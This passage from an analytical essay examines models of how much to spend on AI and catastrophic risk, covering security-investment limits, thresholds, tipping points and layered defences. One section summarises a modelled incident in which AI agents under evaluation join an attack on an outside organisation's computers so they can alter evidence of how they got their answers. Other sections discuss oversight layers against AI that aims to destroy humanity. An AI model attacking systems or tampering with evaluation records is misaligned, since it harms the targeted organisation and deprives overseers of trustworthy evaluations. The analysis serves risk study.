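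$$[v - S(z)]\,L - z$$

so it stops when the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two families of functions, $S = v/(\alpha z+1)^{\beta}$ with $\beta \ge 1$ and $S = v^{\alpha z+1}$, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is always less than $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss $vL$. It is often lower. In one of their cases, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 should spend $100,000, which halves the loss.

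The origin of the $1/e$ is easiest to see with exponential saturation, which obeys the same limit. If the expected loss is $E$ and spending reduces it to $Ee^{-z/c}$, the firm stops at $z = c\ln(E/c)$. As a share of the expected loss, this is

$$\frac{z}{E} = \frac{c}{E}\,\ln\frac{E}{c}$$

which is largest when $c/E = 1/e$, where it equals $1/e$. If $c$ is small, security is cheap and the firm doesn't need to buy much. If $c$ is large, security is so expensive that the firm soon gives up.

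Gordon and Loeb also found that it isn't always best to spend the most on the most vulnerable system. With one set of parameter values for their second family, a firm should spend nothing when $v$ is below about 10% or above about 70%. In this example, effort does the most good at moderate risk, as it does on the logistic success curve.

The 37% limit assumes that the firm faces one threat, has no new fixed costs and gets diminishing returns from the first dollar. It also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result. Gordon and Loeb say that their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses, because a decision maker facing ruin would pay more than the average justifies.

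*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians later extended the rule to many other functions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives the condition as log-convexity, which means that each further dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the one before.

If that percentage does grow, the limit can fail. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used

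$$S = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^{k} \quad\text{for } z < b$$

with no risk left once the firm has spent $b$. When $k$ is just above 2, the best amount can approach 50% of the expected loss. As $k$ approaches 1, the curve becomes almost straight and the figure can approach 100%, because if the first dollar is worth spending then nearly all of them are. An AI measure that could close a route to catastrophe completely might have a curve like this. Willemson adds that there is no reason to think any of the standard functions describes a real security problem.

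### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to human extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that AI poses a one-time risk of extinction about ten years from now, and that spending $x$ per person lowers it to

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

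Here $\delta_0$ is the baseline risk, $\phi$ is the share of it that spending can remove, $N$ is the number of people and $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of spending. As spending rises, the risk falls exponentially toward a floor. To make $\alpha$ easier to judge, Jones defines $\xi$ as the share of the avoidable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem.

In his baseline case, $\delta_0$ is 1% and both $\phi$ and $\xi$ are one half, so spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values an American life at the $10 million that US agencies use and gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

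| Change from the baseline case | Best share of GDP per year | Avoidable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Baseline risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Baseline risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 33% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 76% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 87% |

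The best budget is larger when spending is moderately effective than when it is very effective or hardly effective. When spending is very effective, a smaller budget removes most of the avoidable risk, and reducing the rest is not worth the extra money. A more effective programme therefore should not always get a larger budget.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as a baseline risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded that spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify.

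The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation, though. Jones puts the value of removing all the avoidable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years' GDP. The equations seem to mix units. The effect on risk is based on ten years of spending, but the value of a life is measured in single years of consumption, so the calculation includes only about a tenth of what people give up. The cost also exceeds the benefit in a simpler check. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the ten years of spending would cost about $134,000 per person, while a cut in risk of 0.25 percentage points, at $10 million a life, is worth $25,000.

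With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. Large budgets become worthwhile again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

The response curve matters just as much. Suppose the share of avoidable risk removed rises with the square root of spending and still reaches one half after a year's GDP has been spent. The first dollars then remove far more risk than on Jones's curve, and even with a 1% baseline risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is a little over 0.2% of GDP a year instead of zero. In Jones's original equations, the same change only lowers optimal spending from about 16% of GDP to 13%. Nobody has spent anything like a year's GDP on AI safety, so a guess about what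 that sum would achieve is weak evidence of what the first few billion dollars would achieve.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, because a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction. The amount the planner would pay is an upper limit on sensible spending, but how much to spend within that limit still depends on how much risk the money removes.

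### What is known about returns to AI safety spending

Nobody has measured how the risk of an AI catastrophe changes with spending. Jones doesn't estimate $\xi$ from data and lets it range from 0 to 0.99 in his simulations. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts what the mitigations would cost, so the two estimates for each risk give at most two points on a curve whose effort axis has no scale.

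McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, made one of the few explicit guesses about how risk falls with more years of alignment research. He put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if someone created superintelligent AI immediately, and supposed that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He expected diminishing returns as researchers finish the easier work, but thought that having more researchers, and working on systems closer to the final ones, might roughly offset this.

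Risk can fall linearly over time even if returns to effort are logarithmic. If total effort grows by the same percentage each year, each year adds the same amount to its logarithm and removes the same amount of risk. If the field stopped growing, later years would remove less risk. McAleese's figure is a poor guide to the value of an extra grant because it combines the effect of more work with the effect of time passing.

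He calls his estimates very uncertain, but he needs them only to within a factor of ten to assess whether delaying superintelligence would be worthwhile. That is precise enough for some comparisons. For example, he estimates that a year's delay would lower AI risk by about one percentage point and add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk, from asteroids and the like. Choosing between two safety programmes whose effectiveness differs by a factor of two would require much better evidence.

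Other fields can use past progress to estimate what an extra grant would add. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research budgets grow by 3% a year and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. If returns are logarithmic, each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months. AI safety has no outcome like life expectancy to track. Researchers could count the flaws that each additional testing team finds in a model, which would show how quickly the returns to testing diminish, but they would still have to guess how much each flaw contributes to the chance of catastrophe.

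## Thresholds and tipping points

An intervention has a threshold when it achieves little until enough effort goes into it. The hypothetical inspection scheme that removed no risk until it had $50 million in funding is one example. Safety research could be another, if its results become useful only once researchers know enough. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which feedback moves a system to a different stable state, where it may stay even after the original push has ended.

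The difference matters most to a planner who falls short of the funding needed. A government that gives the inspection scheme $40 million this year can add the other $10 million next year and lose only time. If the system passes a tipping point in the meantime, the extra $10 million may achieve nothing.

### Thresholds in an unknown place

Suppose an intervention works completely once effort reaches a threshold $T$ and not at all before, and effort is now at 20 units. If $T$ is known to be 30, adding one unit has no effect, but adding ten guarantees success. If $T$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10 and 50, each extra unit raises the probability of success by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points.

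In general, let $F(x)$ be the probability that the threshold is no higher than $x$. Effort $x$ then succeeds with probability $F(x)$, and the marginal effect is the slope of $F$, which is the probability density of the threshold at the current level of effort:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\Pr(T \le x) = f(x)$$

The last row of the table uses a density that rises in a straight line from zero at 10 to a peak at 30, then falls back to zero at 50.

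| Belief about the threshold | Next unit buys | Next 10 units buy | Chance that 20 units are already enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 | 0 points | 100 points | 0% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 10 to 50 | 2.5 points | 25 points | 25% |
| From 10 to 50, most likely near 30 | 2.6 points | 37.5 points | 12.5% |

Under the last of these beliefs, the marginal effect rises to 5 points per unit at 30 units and then diminishes. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns follow from the same rule, with a density that falls as spending grows. If the planner can see that 20 units have not worked, the uniform belief narrows to the range from 20 to 50, and the next unit has an effect of 3.3 points.

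Uncertainty can change a ranking even when the average threshold stays the same. Suppose the inspection scheme is equally likely to need any amount up to $100 million. It still needs $50 million on average, but every $10 million removes an expected 0.6 points of risk. A foundation with $20 million that was sure of the $50 million figure would spend everything on research and remove 2.5 points. A foundation with this uncertainty should put its second $10 million into inspections, because spending it on research would remove only 0.5 points.

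The averages are smooth, but the outcome is still all or nothing. Under the uniform belief, a grant of one unit has a 97.5% chance of changing nothing, so it is valuable to find out where the threshold is. Suppose a planner has 10 units to spend, and each unit spent on an alternative programme achieves 2% as much as passing the threshold would. Without more information, the threshold programme is the better choice, because it achieves 25% of that benefit on average and the alternative achieves 20%. A planner who could learn $T$ first would spend just enough to pass it when it lies between 20 and 30, and would put any remaining units into the alternative. If $T$ were higher, all 10 units would go to the alternative. This policy achieves 42.5% on average, so the information adds 17.5 percentage points, almost as much as the whole alternative programme achieves.

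### A race between capability and prevention

A ball on hilly ground rolls into one valley or another, depending on which side of the ridge it starts on. A system with two resting places like this is bistable. The starting points that lead to a given resting place form its basin, and the boundary between two basins is the separatrix. The ridge has a saddle point, where the ball could balance. A ball displaced along the ridge rolls back to the saddle, but one displaced to either side rolls away from it.

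Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a race of this kind between an attacker who uses AI and a defender. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the paper gives only their own views. Let $a$ be the attacker's capability and $P$ the defender's stock of prevention, such as credentials withdrawn from AI agents and vulnerable systems hardened against attack. They change according to

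$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left(\mu e^{-\theta P} - \delta\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \bar{\pi} - \xi a$$

Without prevention, the attacker's capability grows at rate $\mu$ and decays at rate $\delta$. Prevention slows the growth, and $\theta$ controls how strongly. The defender adds prevention at a steady rate $\bar{\pi}$, while each unit of capability erodes it at rate $\xi$ by opening new routes of attack. This creates a feedback loop, because weaker prevention lets capability grow faster, which in turn erodes prevention faster. The hazard of an irreversible catastrophe is proportional to $ae^{-\theta P}$.

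Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the model with $\mu=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$, $\theta=1$, $\bar{\pi}=0.3$ and $\xi=0.5$. Prevention is constant when $a = 0.3/0.5 = 0.60$, and capability is constant when $e^{-P} = 0.1/0.5$, or $P = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The only equilibrium, (0.60, 1.61), is a saddle. On one side of the separatrix, prevention outpaces the attacker and the hazard falls towards zero. On the other, the attacker erodes prevention to nothing and the hazard grows without limit. In each case, either prevention or capability keeps growing while the other falls to zero, so the model has two basins but no stable equilibrium, and is not bistable in the strict sense.

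The separatrix has an exact formula. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

$$\bar{\pi}\ln a - \xi a + \frac{\mu}{\theta}e^{-\theta P} + \delta P$$

stays constant along any path. The separatrix is the path that leads into the saddle, so every point on it shares the saddle's value, about −0.192. Solving for $a$ gives the highest capability that the defender can still contain from each starting stock of prevention.

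| Prevention at the start | Highest containable capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 1.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.08 |

Suppose the attacker's capability starts at 0.05 and the defender has no prevention and no programme to build it. Capability then grows at a rate of 0.4 and reaches 0.12 after about 2.2 units of time. A programme that adds 0.3 units of prevention per unit of time will contain the attacker if it begins before that moment. If it begins later, it only delays the runaway, however long it continues. Waiting for capability to double once more raises the required rate from 0.30 to 0.43, and waiting for two doublings raises it to 0.66.

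Each of those figures is a threshold in the response curve, and each rises with every delay. If the defender doesn't know when the deadline falls, the density rule applies to time as well as to effort. For example, if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten years, each year of delay lowers the programme's chance of working by 10 percentage points.

The starting point can also reverse a ranking. Nagaraj and Lee treat the ratio $\bar{\pi}/\xi$ as the quantity that governs the race. A defender could double it by adding prevention twice as fast, or by halving the rate at which new capability erodes prevention by opening new routes of attack. Both measures move the saddle to a capability of 1.2, but they move the rest of the separatrix differently. A defender with little prevention gains more from adding it faster. From a start with no prevention, this raises the highest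 containable capability from 0.12 to 0.42, while halving the erosion raises it only to 0.24. A defender who already has a lot of prevention and faces a strong attacker gains more from slowing the erosion. From a start with 3 units of prevention, the highest containable capability is 2.16 with the erosion halved, compared with 1.84 when prevention is added twice as fast.

Some measures don't have to keep pace with the attacker. If the defender can remove a whole class of dangerous action, for example by deleting the tool that makes it possible, Nagaraj and Lee set the hazard from that class to zero permanently, whatever the attacker's capability. In their illustration, this has a one-time cost of 2 units. Monitoring for less serious, reversible harm does have to keep pace, and its total discounted cost rises from 5 units when the attacker's capability is static to 50 when it grows by 9% per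 unit of time. The two measures protect against different harms, so the comparison shows only how their costs respond to growth in capability. Deletion isn't an option for the many dangerous capabilities that also have legitimate uses.

All these numbers are illustrative. The model has one attacker, no randomness and a defender who never changes course. Nagaraj and Lee identify the growth rate of offensive AI capability, which nobody knows, as the number that determines which side of the boundary the world is on.

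### When stopping is harder than preventing

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In such a system, a measure that would have prevented a change may be too weak to undo it.

Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, found an effect of this kind in a model of a 2026 incident in which many AI agents, while undergoing an evaluation, joined an attack on an outside organisation's computers. A mean-field game is a model of a population so large that each member responds to the crowd as a whole and not to particular others. The agents in this one think the evaluator may check how they obtained their answers, and an attack might let them alter the evidence. Leaving out a term for benefits to the group, an agent gains by attacking if

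$$b\,\psi > (1-b)\,\eta \qquad\text{or}\qquad b > \frac{\eta}{\eta+\psi}$$

where $b$ is the agent's belief that the evaluator will check, $\psi$ is the rate at which an attacker can alter its own record, and $\eta$ is the rate at which it expects someone to catch it and shut it down.

In one extension, the attackers may discover a better method, which raises $\psi$. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and a discovery would raise $\psi$ from 1 to 9. An attack can start only if the agents' belief exceeds 50%, because nobody looks for the better method until someone attacks. An attack may lead to the discovery, after which it can keep drawing in agents at any belief above 10%. Lowering the agents' belief from 60% to 40% would therefore prevent an attack but might not stop one already under way. Graber concludes that an intervention on beliefs must be in place before an attack starts. In one of his calculations,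 with a belief of 40% and the same parameters, the model has one equilibrium in which no agents attack and another in which 70% do.

Making the record impossible to alter doesn't have this timing problem. An agent that expects some chance of getting caught then gains nothing by joining at any belief short of certainty. An unalterable record also avoids a serious drawback of lowering the belief. An evaluator who convinces agents that nobody will check gives up a large part of the evaluation.

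The evidence for this hysteresis is weak. Allowing for a discovery barely improved the fit to the incident. The typical error in the cumulative share of agents attacking was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the basic model and 4.3 for a simple S-curve. The second equilibrium appeared at 9% of the parameter combinations Graber tried, and wherever it matched the record well, the match disappeared when he used finer time steps. A version in which the agents hold different beliefs and don't influence one another reduced the error to about 2 points. He also found that a handful of coordinating agents made the real discoveries, whereas the extension assumes that discoveries come from the mass of attackers.

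Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, apply similar reasoning to people who let AI do their work and lose the skill to do it themselves. Such people would be less able to take over if the AI failed. In the model, $H$ is human capability, $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate and $K$ is the AI's capability, all between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

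$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H) + sD\right]$$

People learn by practising the tasks they keep, at a rate governed by $\alpha$, and forget at a rate governed by $\beta$. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate (the term with $s$). The parameter $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing. As long as $K$ is below 1, this system is bistable in the strict sense. One stable state has full human capability and no delegation, and the other has no human capability and total delegation.

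A saddle lies between the two stable states, at $H = K + (s/\gamma)D$, so human capability there is higher than the AI's. As $K$ approaches 1, the saddle moves towards the state of full capability, so smaller and smaller disturbances can push people into the other basin.

Park and colleagues argue that the loss is close to irreversible, because people with almost no capability have little to build on. They put the recovery time at roughly $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$. This seems too long if people stop delegating completely ($D=0$), because the exact solution for $H$ then has capability climbing from zero to one half in about $4.6/\alpha$. Their own sensitivity test also suggests that the estimate is too long, since lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthens recovery only from 28 to 78 time units. Recovery could still take very long if $\alpha$ is small, but the main obstacle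 in the model is that people with no skill have every reason to keep delegating while the AI is available.

Requiring people to do some tasks unaided addresses that obstacle directly. In simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, human capability ended at 0.159 without a requirement. Requiring people to do 10% of tasks unaided raised it to 0.218, and requirements of 20%, 30% and 40% raised it to 0.305, 0.418 and 0.528. The step from 30% to 40% added almost twice as much as the first 10%, so a planner who judged the policy by a pilot with a low requirement would underrate it.

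### Random shocks near a threshold

In Park and colleagues' equations, the state of full human capability disappears only when $K$ reaches 1, but their simulated populations collapse earlier. In simulations of 100 people with random events, average capability stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at $K=0.85$ and 0.16 at $K=0.90$. The collapse comes earlier because random events push people across the separatrix before $K$ reaches 1. Park and colleagues report a critical value of about 0.85, which is where capability fell most steeply in these simulations. This value ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied other parameters.

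Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, focuses on random variation in a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on a system, near a critical value. Below that value losses are zero, and above it the system jumps to a harmful state. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then essentially the chance of crossing the threshold.

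This is true for losses up to the smallest that a crossing can cause. If every crossing kills at least a million people, the chance of losing at least a million is the chance of a crossing. The claim fails for large enough losses, because the chance of a crossing is fixed, while the chance of a loss greater than $y$ falls towards zero as $y$ grows.

In Perrier's setting, the threshold is known and the system's position is uncertain, the reverse of the uncertain-threshold case. A small shift in the average position again changes the risk in proportion to the probability density at the threshold, but reducing the fluctuations can lower the risk more. Suppose the parameter follows a normal distribution with its mean two standard deviations below the critical value, so it crosses that value 2.3% of the time. Lowering the mean by a fifth of a standard deviation cuts this to 1.4%, while shrinking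 the standard deviation by a fifth cuts it to 0.6%. Steady limits on how far a system can depart from normal operation may therefore help more than a slightly lower average level of risk.

### Thresholds that the models assume

The main objection to these four models is that each assumes the shape that produces its threshold.

Perrier most openly assumes both the critical value and a jump to a distant state beyond it. The standard formula he uses as an example, $V = x^3 - \alpha x$, doesn't produce such a jump. Past the threshold, its stable state is at $x=\sqrt{\alpha/3}$, which starts near zero and grows gradually with $\alpha$. Below the threshold it has no stable state, although the argument requires a safe one there. Perrier leaves finding such parameters in real AI systems to future work.

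Park and colleagues used more data, estimating forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, pilots and people who navigate by GPS, and fitting the learning equation to school test scores from 15 countries. But both stable states exist for every positive value of $\beta$, so no forgetting rate they could have found would have been evidence against the tipping point. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

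Changing one assumption removes the separatrix from Nagaraj and Lee's model of the race between capability and prevention. They let the erosion of prevention grow in proportion to the attacker's capability, without limit. If erosion instead levels off at 0.25 per unit of time, perhaps because there are only so many routes of attack, a defender who adds 0.3 per unit of time always gains at least 0.05. Prevention then keeps rising and eventually contains the attacker from any starting point. The race would still not be safe, because capability could rise about a hundredfold before falling if the defender started with no prevention. But a late start would no longer be hopeless, and the case for acting before a particular deadline would be much weaker.

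### Looking for a threshold in advance

Some thresholds are visible in the design of a measure. For example, inspecting nine of ten large data centres leaves a gap that only inspecting the tenth would close. Thresholds that arise from feedback are harder to find, because the system may show little sign of them until it passes one.

One possible sign of an approaching tipping point is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to return to its resting state after a small disturbance as that state becomes less stable. If disturbances die away at rate $\lambda$ and random shocks keep arriving with strength $\sigma$, the variance of the system is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, so its fluctuations grow as $\lambda$ falls. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skills for slower recovery and larger fluctuations.

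In their equations, a temporary surge in delegation near the state of full human capability fades at rate $\gamma(1-K)$, so it should last 3.3 times as long at $K=0.85$ as at $K=0.5$, and ten times as long at $K=0.95$. Employers could look for this slowing by tracking how quickly people return to unaided work after a busy period in which they relied on AI. However, the simulated collapse is steepest near $K=0.85$, where the slowing is still modest and other causes could easily explain it.

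Critical slowing down gives no warning in the race model because the system has no stable equilibrium to return to. Starting with 1 unit of prevention, the defender contains an attacker whose capability starts at 0.35 but loses to one whose capability starts at 0.45. In both cases, capability initially grows at the same 8% rate and prevention rises. In the losing case, prevention keeps rising for more than four units of time before it falls. The hazard isn't a reliable guide either, because from a capability of 0.1 with no prevention, it rises at first even though the defender will win. To tell which side of the boundary they are on, defenders would have to estimate how fast they can add prevention and how many new routes of attack each gain in capability opens.

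A more direct test is to start the same system from different places and see whether it ends up in different states. Graber did this in computer calculations that started once with nobody attacking and once with everybody attacking. Researchers could try it with two groups of real AI agents in a sealed environment, giving both the same information but seeding one with agents that are already misbehaving. If the groups converge, there is no evidence of hysteresis under those conditions. If they remain different, a measure that works on the unseeded group has to be tested on the seeded one before anyone relies on it to stop an attack in progress.

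For human skills, Park and colleagues propose checking whether people regain skills as readily as they lost them once the AI is taken away, and whether human capability drops abruptly as AI improves. Data on the second question should already be accumulating. They estimate AI capability by comparing AI and expert scores on four professional benchmarks, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later models at 0.94 or more, past their critical value. They warn, though, that benchmarks may overstate competence. Their estimate for pilots implies a skill loss of only about 0.2% a month, so even a real tipping point could take years to show up in some professions.

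## How interventions change one another's value

A response curve or a threshold describes what one intervention does while everything else stays the same. But governments and developers run many interventions at once, and each can change what the others achieve. Two interventions are substitutes if each lowers the other's value, and complements if each raises it. Two filters for the same dangerous request are probably substitutes. Testing models for danger and giving a regulator the power to block releases are complements, because the regulator can use the test results to decide which releases to block.

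### Layers against one risk

A defence layer is one of several barriers that must all fail before a catastrophe happens. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. If the layers fail with probabilities $c$, $g$ and $e$, each estimated on the assumption that the layers before it have failed, the probability of extinction is

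$$p = c \cdot g \cdot e$$

Here are some invented values that give an extinction risk of 0.1%.

| Layer | Chance that it fails | Risk removed by halving that chance | Risk removed by lowering it one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 10% | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |
| Response | 50% | 0.05 points | 0.002 points |
| Resilience | 2% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |

Halving any layer's failure rate halves the product, so a halving is worth the same at every layer. Lowering a failure rate by one percentage point does the most good on the strongest layer, because one point is half of 2% but only a fiftieth of 50%. But taking a point off 2% may be much harder than taking one off 50%, so the strongest layer isn't necessarily the best place to spend money. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which layer's failure rate they can halve the most times with their budget. For example,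 a large asteroid impact would almost certainly cause global damage, and little can be done about that at the response stage. They would therefore spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

They also conclude that a large budget should cover every layer with a decent chance of stopping the risk, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. This holds only if later halvings of a layer's failure rate cost more than earlier ones, which is a stronger condition than ordinary diminishing returns. If every halving cost the same, returns in percentage points would still diminish, since each halving removes half as many points as the one before, but the planner should put the whole budget, however large, into the layer that is cheapest to halve.

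Suppose each halving of an intervention's failure rate costs twice as much as the one before, and the first halving costs 1 unit for prevention, 2 for response and 4 for resilience. A planner with 5 units should halve prevention's failure rate twice and response's once, which cuts the risk to an eighth and leaves nothing for resilience. With 17 units, the best plan is three halvings for prevention, two for response and one for resilience, which cuts the risk to 1/64. Spending the 17 units on prevention alone would buy only four halvings and cut the risk to 1/16. The best plans follow the rule of equalising marginal effects, with effects measured in halvings.

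Layers are substitutes when risk reduction is measured in percentage points, because improving one makes improving another less valuable. In the table, halving prevention's failure rate removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, but only 0.025 if someone else has already halved the failure rate of response. Improvements to the other layers keep their order because they all lose the same proportion of their value. The loss matters when a planner compares these improvements with work on a different risk.

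### When layers fail together

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne apply the idea to AI in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). As Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, describes their model, it has four layers, each a way for humanity to survive:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
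- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%.

Grossi argues that someone who knows nothing about these layers should still expect a higher figure. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if some of the AI is aligned, meaning that its goals are safe. Suppose half of the promising methods of oversight depend on alignment. Once alignment has failed, those methods are useless, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%:

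$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 9.375\%$$

Some other methods might amount to a ban on powerful AI, and those are useless too if the ban has already failed. If three kinds of method are equally likely and only one still works, oversight fails with probability 5/6 and the total rises to 10.4%. Grossi calls the first increase, from 6.25% to 9.375%, roughly 33%, but it is 50%.

The correction is in the right direction, because a backup is less useful if it relies on the layer it is meant to back up, but its size is arbitrary. Dividing the methods of oversight into ten kinds instead of three would give a different answer, and Grossi acknowledges that assigning equal probabilities this way is controversial. His assumptions are also not quite consistent. If alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding and guarantees that AI-based oversight works, that kind of oversight must have at least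 a 50% chance of working, but his split gives it 25%. The original formula also already uses conditional probabilities, so someone who had carefully considered how well oversight would work after alignment failed, and estimated 50%, would have nothing to correct.

Dependence between layers can change the ranking of interventions as well as the total risk. If all four layers have a 50% failure rate, lowering the failure rate of either alignment or oversight by 10 percentage points removes 1.25 points of risk. If oversight's failure rate is really 75%, the same improvement to oversight still removes 1.25 points, but the same improvement to alignment removes about 1.9, because oversight is less likely to stop a failure of alignment.

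Grossi also points out that humanity may have ways to survive that nobody has listed. One extra layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%, and four would reduce it to 0.39%. If these unknown layers work independently of the others, they reduce the value of every known measure by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same even though the total is uncertain by a factor of 16.

Layers can also fail together because something outside them weakens them all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so congested that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two collided on the runway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise a similar concern in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about institutions that all depend on the same AI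 models or infrastructure.

The effect can be large even when each safeguard has a good record. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose that conditions are bad 5% of the time, perhaps because developers are racing each other, and that each safeguard fails 90% of the time in bad conditions and about 5.8% of the time in normal ones. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, but they now fail together 4.4% of the time, and more than nine-tenths of these double failures happen in bad conditions.

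Making one safeguard perfect in normal conditions would reduce double failures by only about 7%, while halving the frequency of bad conditions would reduce them by almost half. A planner who knew only each safeguard's own failure rate couldn't tell these options apart, because that rate is 10% whether or not the failures are correlated. Safety teams would have to record how often safeguards fail at the same time to see the difference.

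This is an argument for reducing what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call risk factors, such as poor international governance, which may never cause extinction themselves but weaken several layers. A risk factor that raises the failure rate of each of the three layers by a quarter nearly doubles the risk, because $1.25^3 \approx 1.95$.

### Separate risks

Layers protect against a catastrophe that happens only if all of them fail. With separate risks, any one is enough for a catastrophe, and survival requires avoiding them all. If two risks $p_1$ and $p_2$ are independent, the chance of survival is

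$$S = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Removing a 20% risk when the only other risk is 10% raises the chance of survival from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 points. If the other risk is 90%, it raises the chance from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points, because the other catastrophe would usually happen anyway.

Measures against separate risks are therefore complements. In the next table, two measures each halve a different 40% probability. In the top row, each 40% is the chance that a layer fails, and in the bottom row it is the chance of a separate catastrophe.

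| What the measures act on | Survival with neither | With one | With both | Added by the first | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers against one risk | 84% | 92% | 96% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Two separate risks | 36% | 48% | 64% | 12 points | 16 points |

Removing a risk $p$ completely multiplies the chance of survival by $1/(1-p)$, which adds

$$S \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

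The value of removing a risk is therefore proportional to its odds. If the only two risks are 10% and 20%, removing the larger adds 2.25 times as much as removing the smaller, although it is only twice as likely. If they are 10% and 90%, removing the larger adds 81 times as much. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord warns that risks don't simply add up and that removing one makes it more valuable to remove the rest.

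This complementarity is modest when each risk is small, as Elga said of the survival budgets in his study. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with one in ten from unaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. If the risks are independent, removing the pandemic risk adds about 2.9 percentage points to the chance of survival today and would add 3.2 if the AI risk were gone. Removing the AI risk therefore raises the value of pandemic work by only a ninth. For someone who puts the AI risk at 90% and otherwise agrees with Ord, removing the pandemic risk adds 0.3 points today and would add 3.2 if the AI risk were gone, about ten times as much.

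The value of removing one risk also depends on how it correlates with the others. A 10% risk and a 20% risk give a 28% chance of at least one catastrophe if they are independent. The chance is 20% if the less likely catastrophe happens only in worlds where the other does, and 30% if the two never happen in the same world. Removing the 10% risk could therefore lower the total risk by anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points.

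Epidemiologists know a version of this problem as competing risks: a patient who is cured of one disease lives long enough to die of another. Suppose that two causes of catastrophe each have a hazard $h$ of 5% per year. The chance that a given one of them strikes first within $T$ years is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2hT}\right)$$

which is 43% over 20 years, so the total risk is 86%. Someone might expect the removal of one cause to save 43 points. The total would fall only to 63%, a gain of 23 points, because the remaining cause has more time in which to strike.

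### Disasters that leave people poorer

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies catastrophes that leave most people alive but poorer. It shows that a society can't decide which of them to avert by running a separate cost-benefit test on each one.

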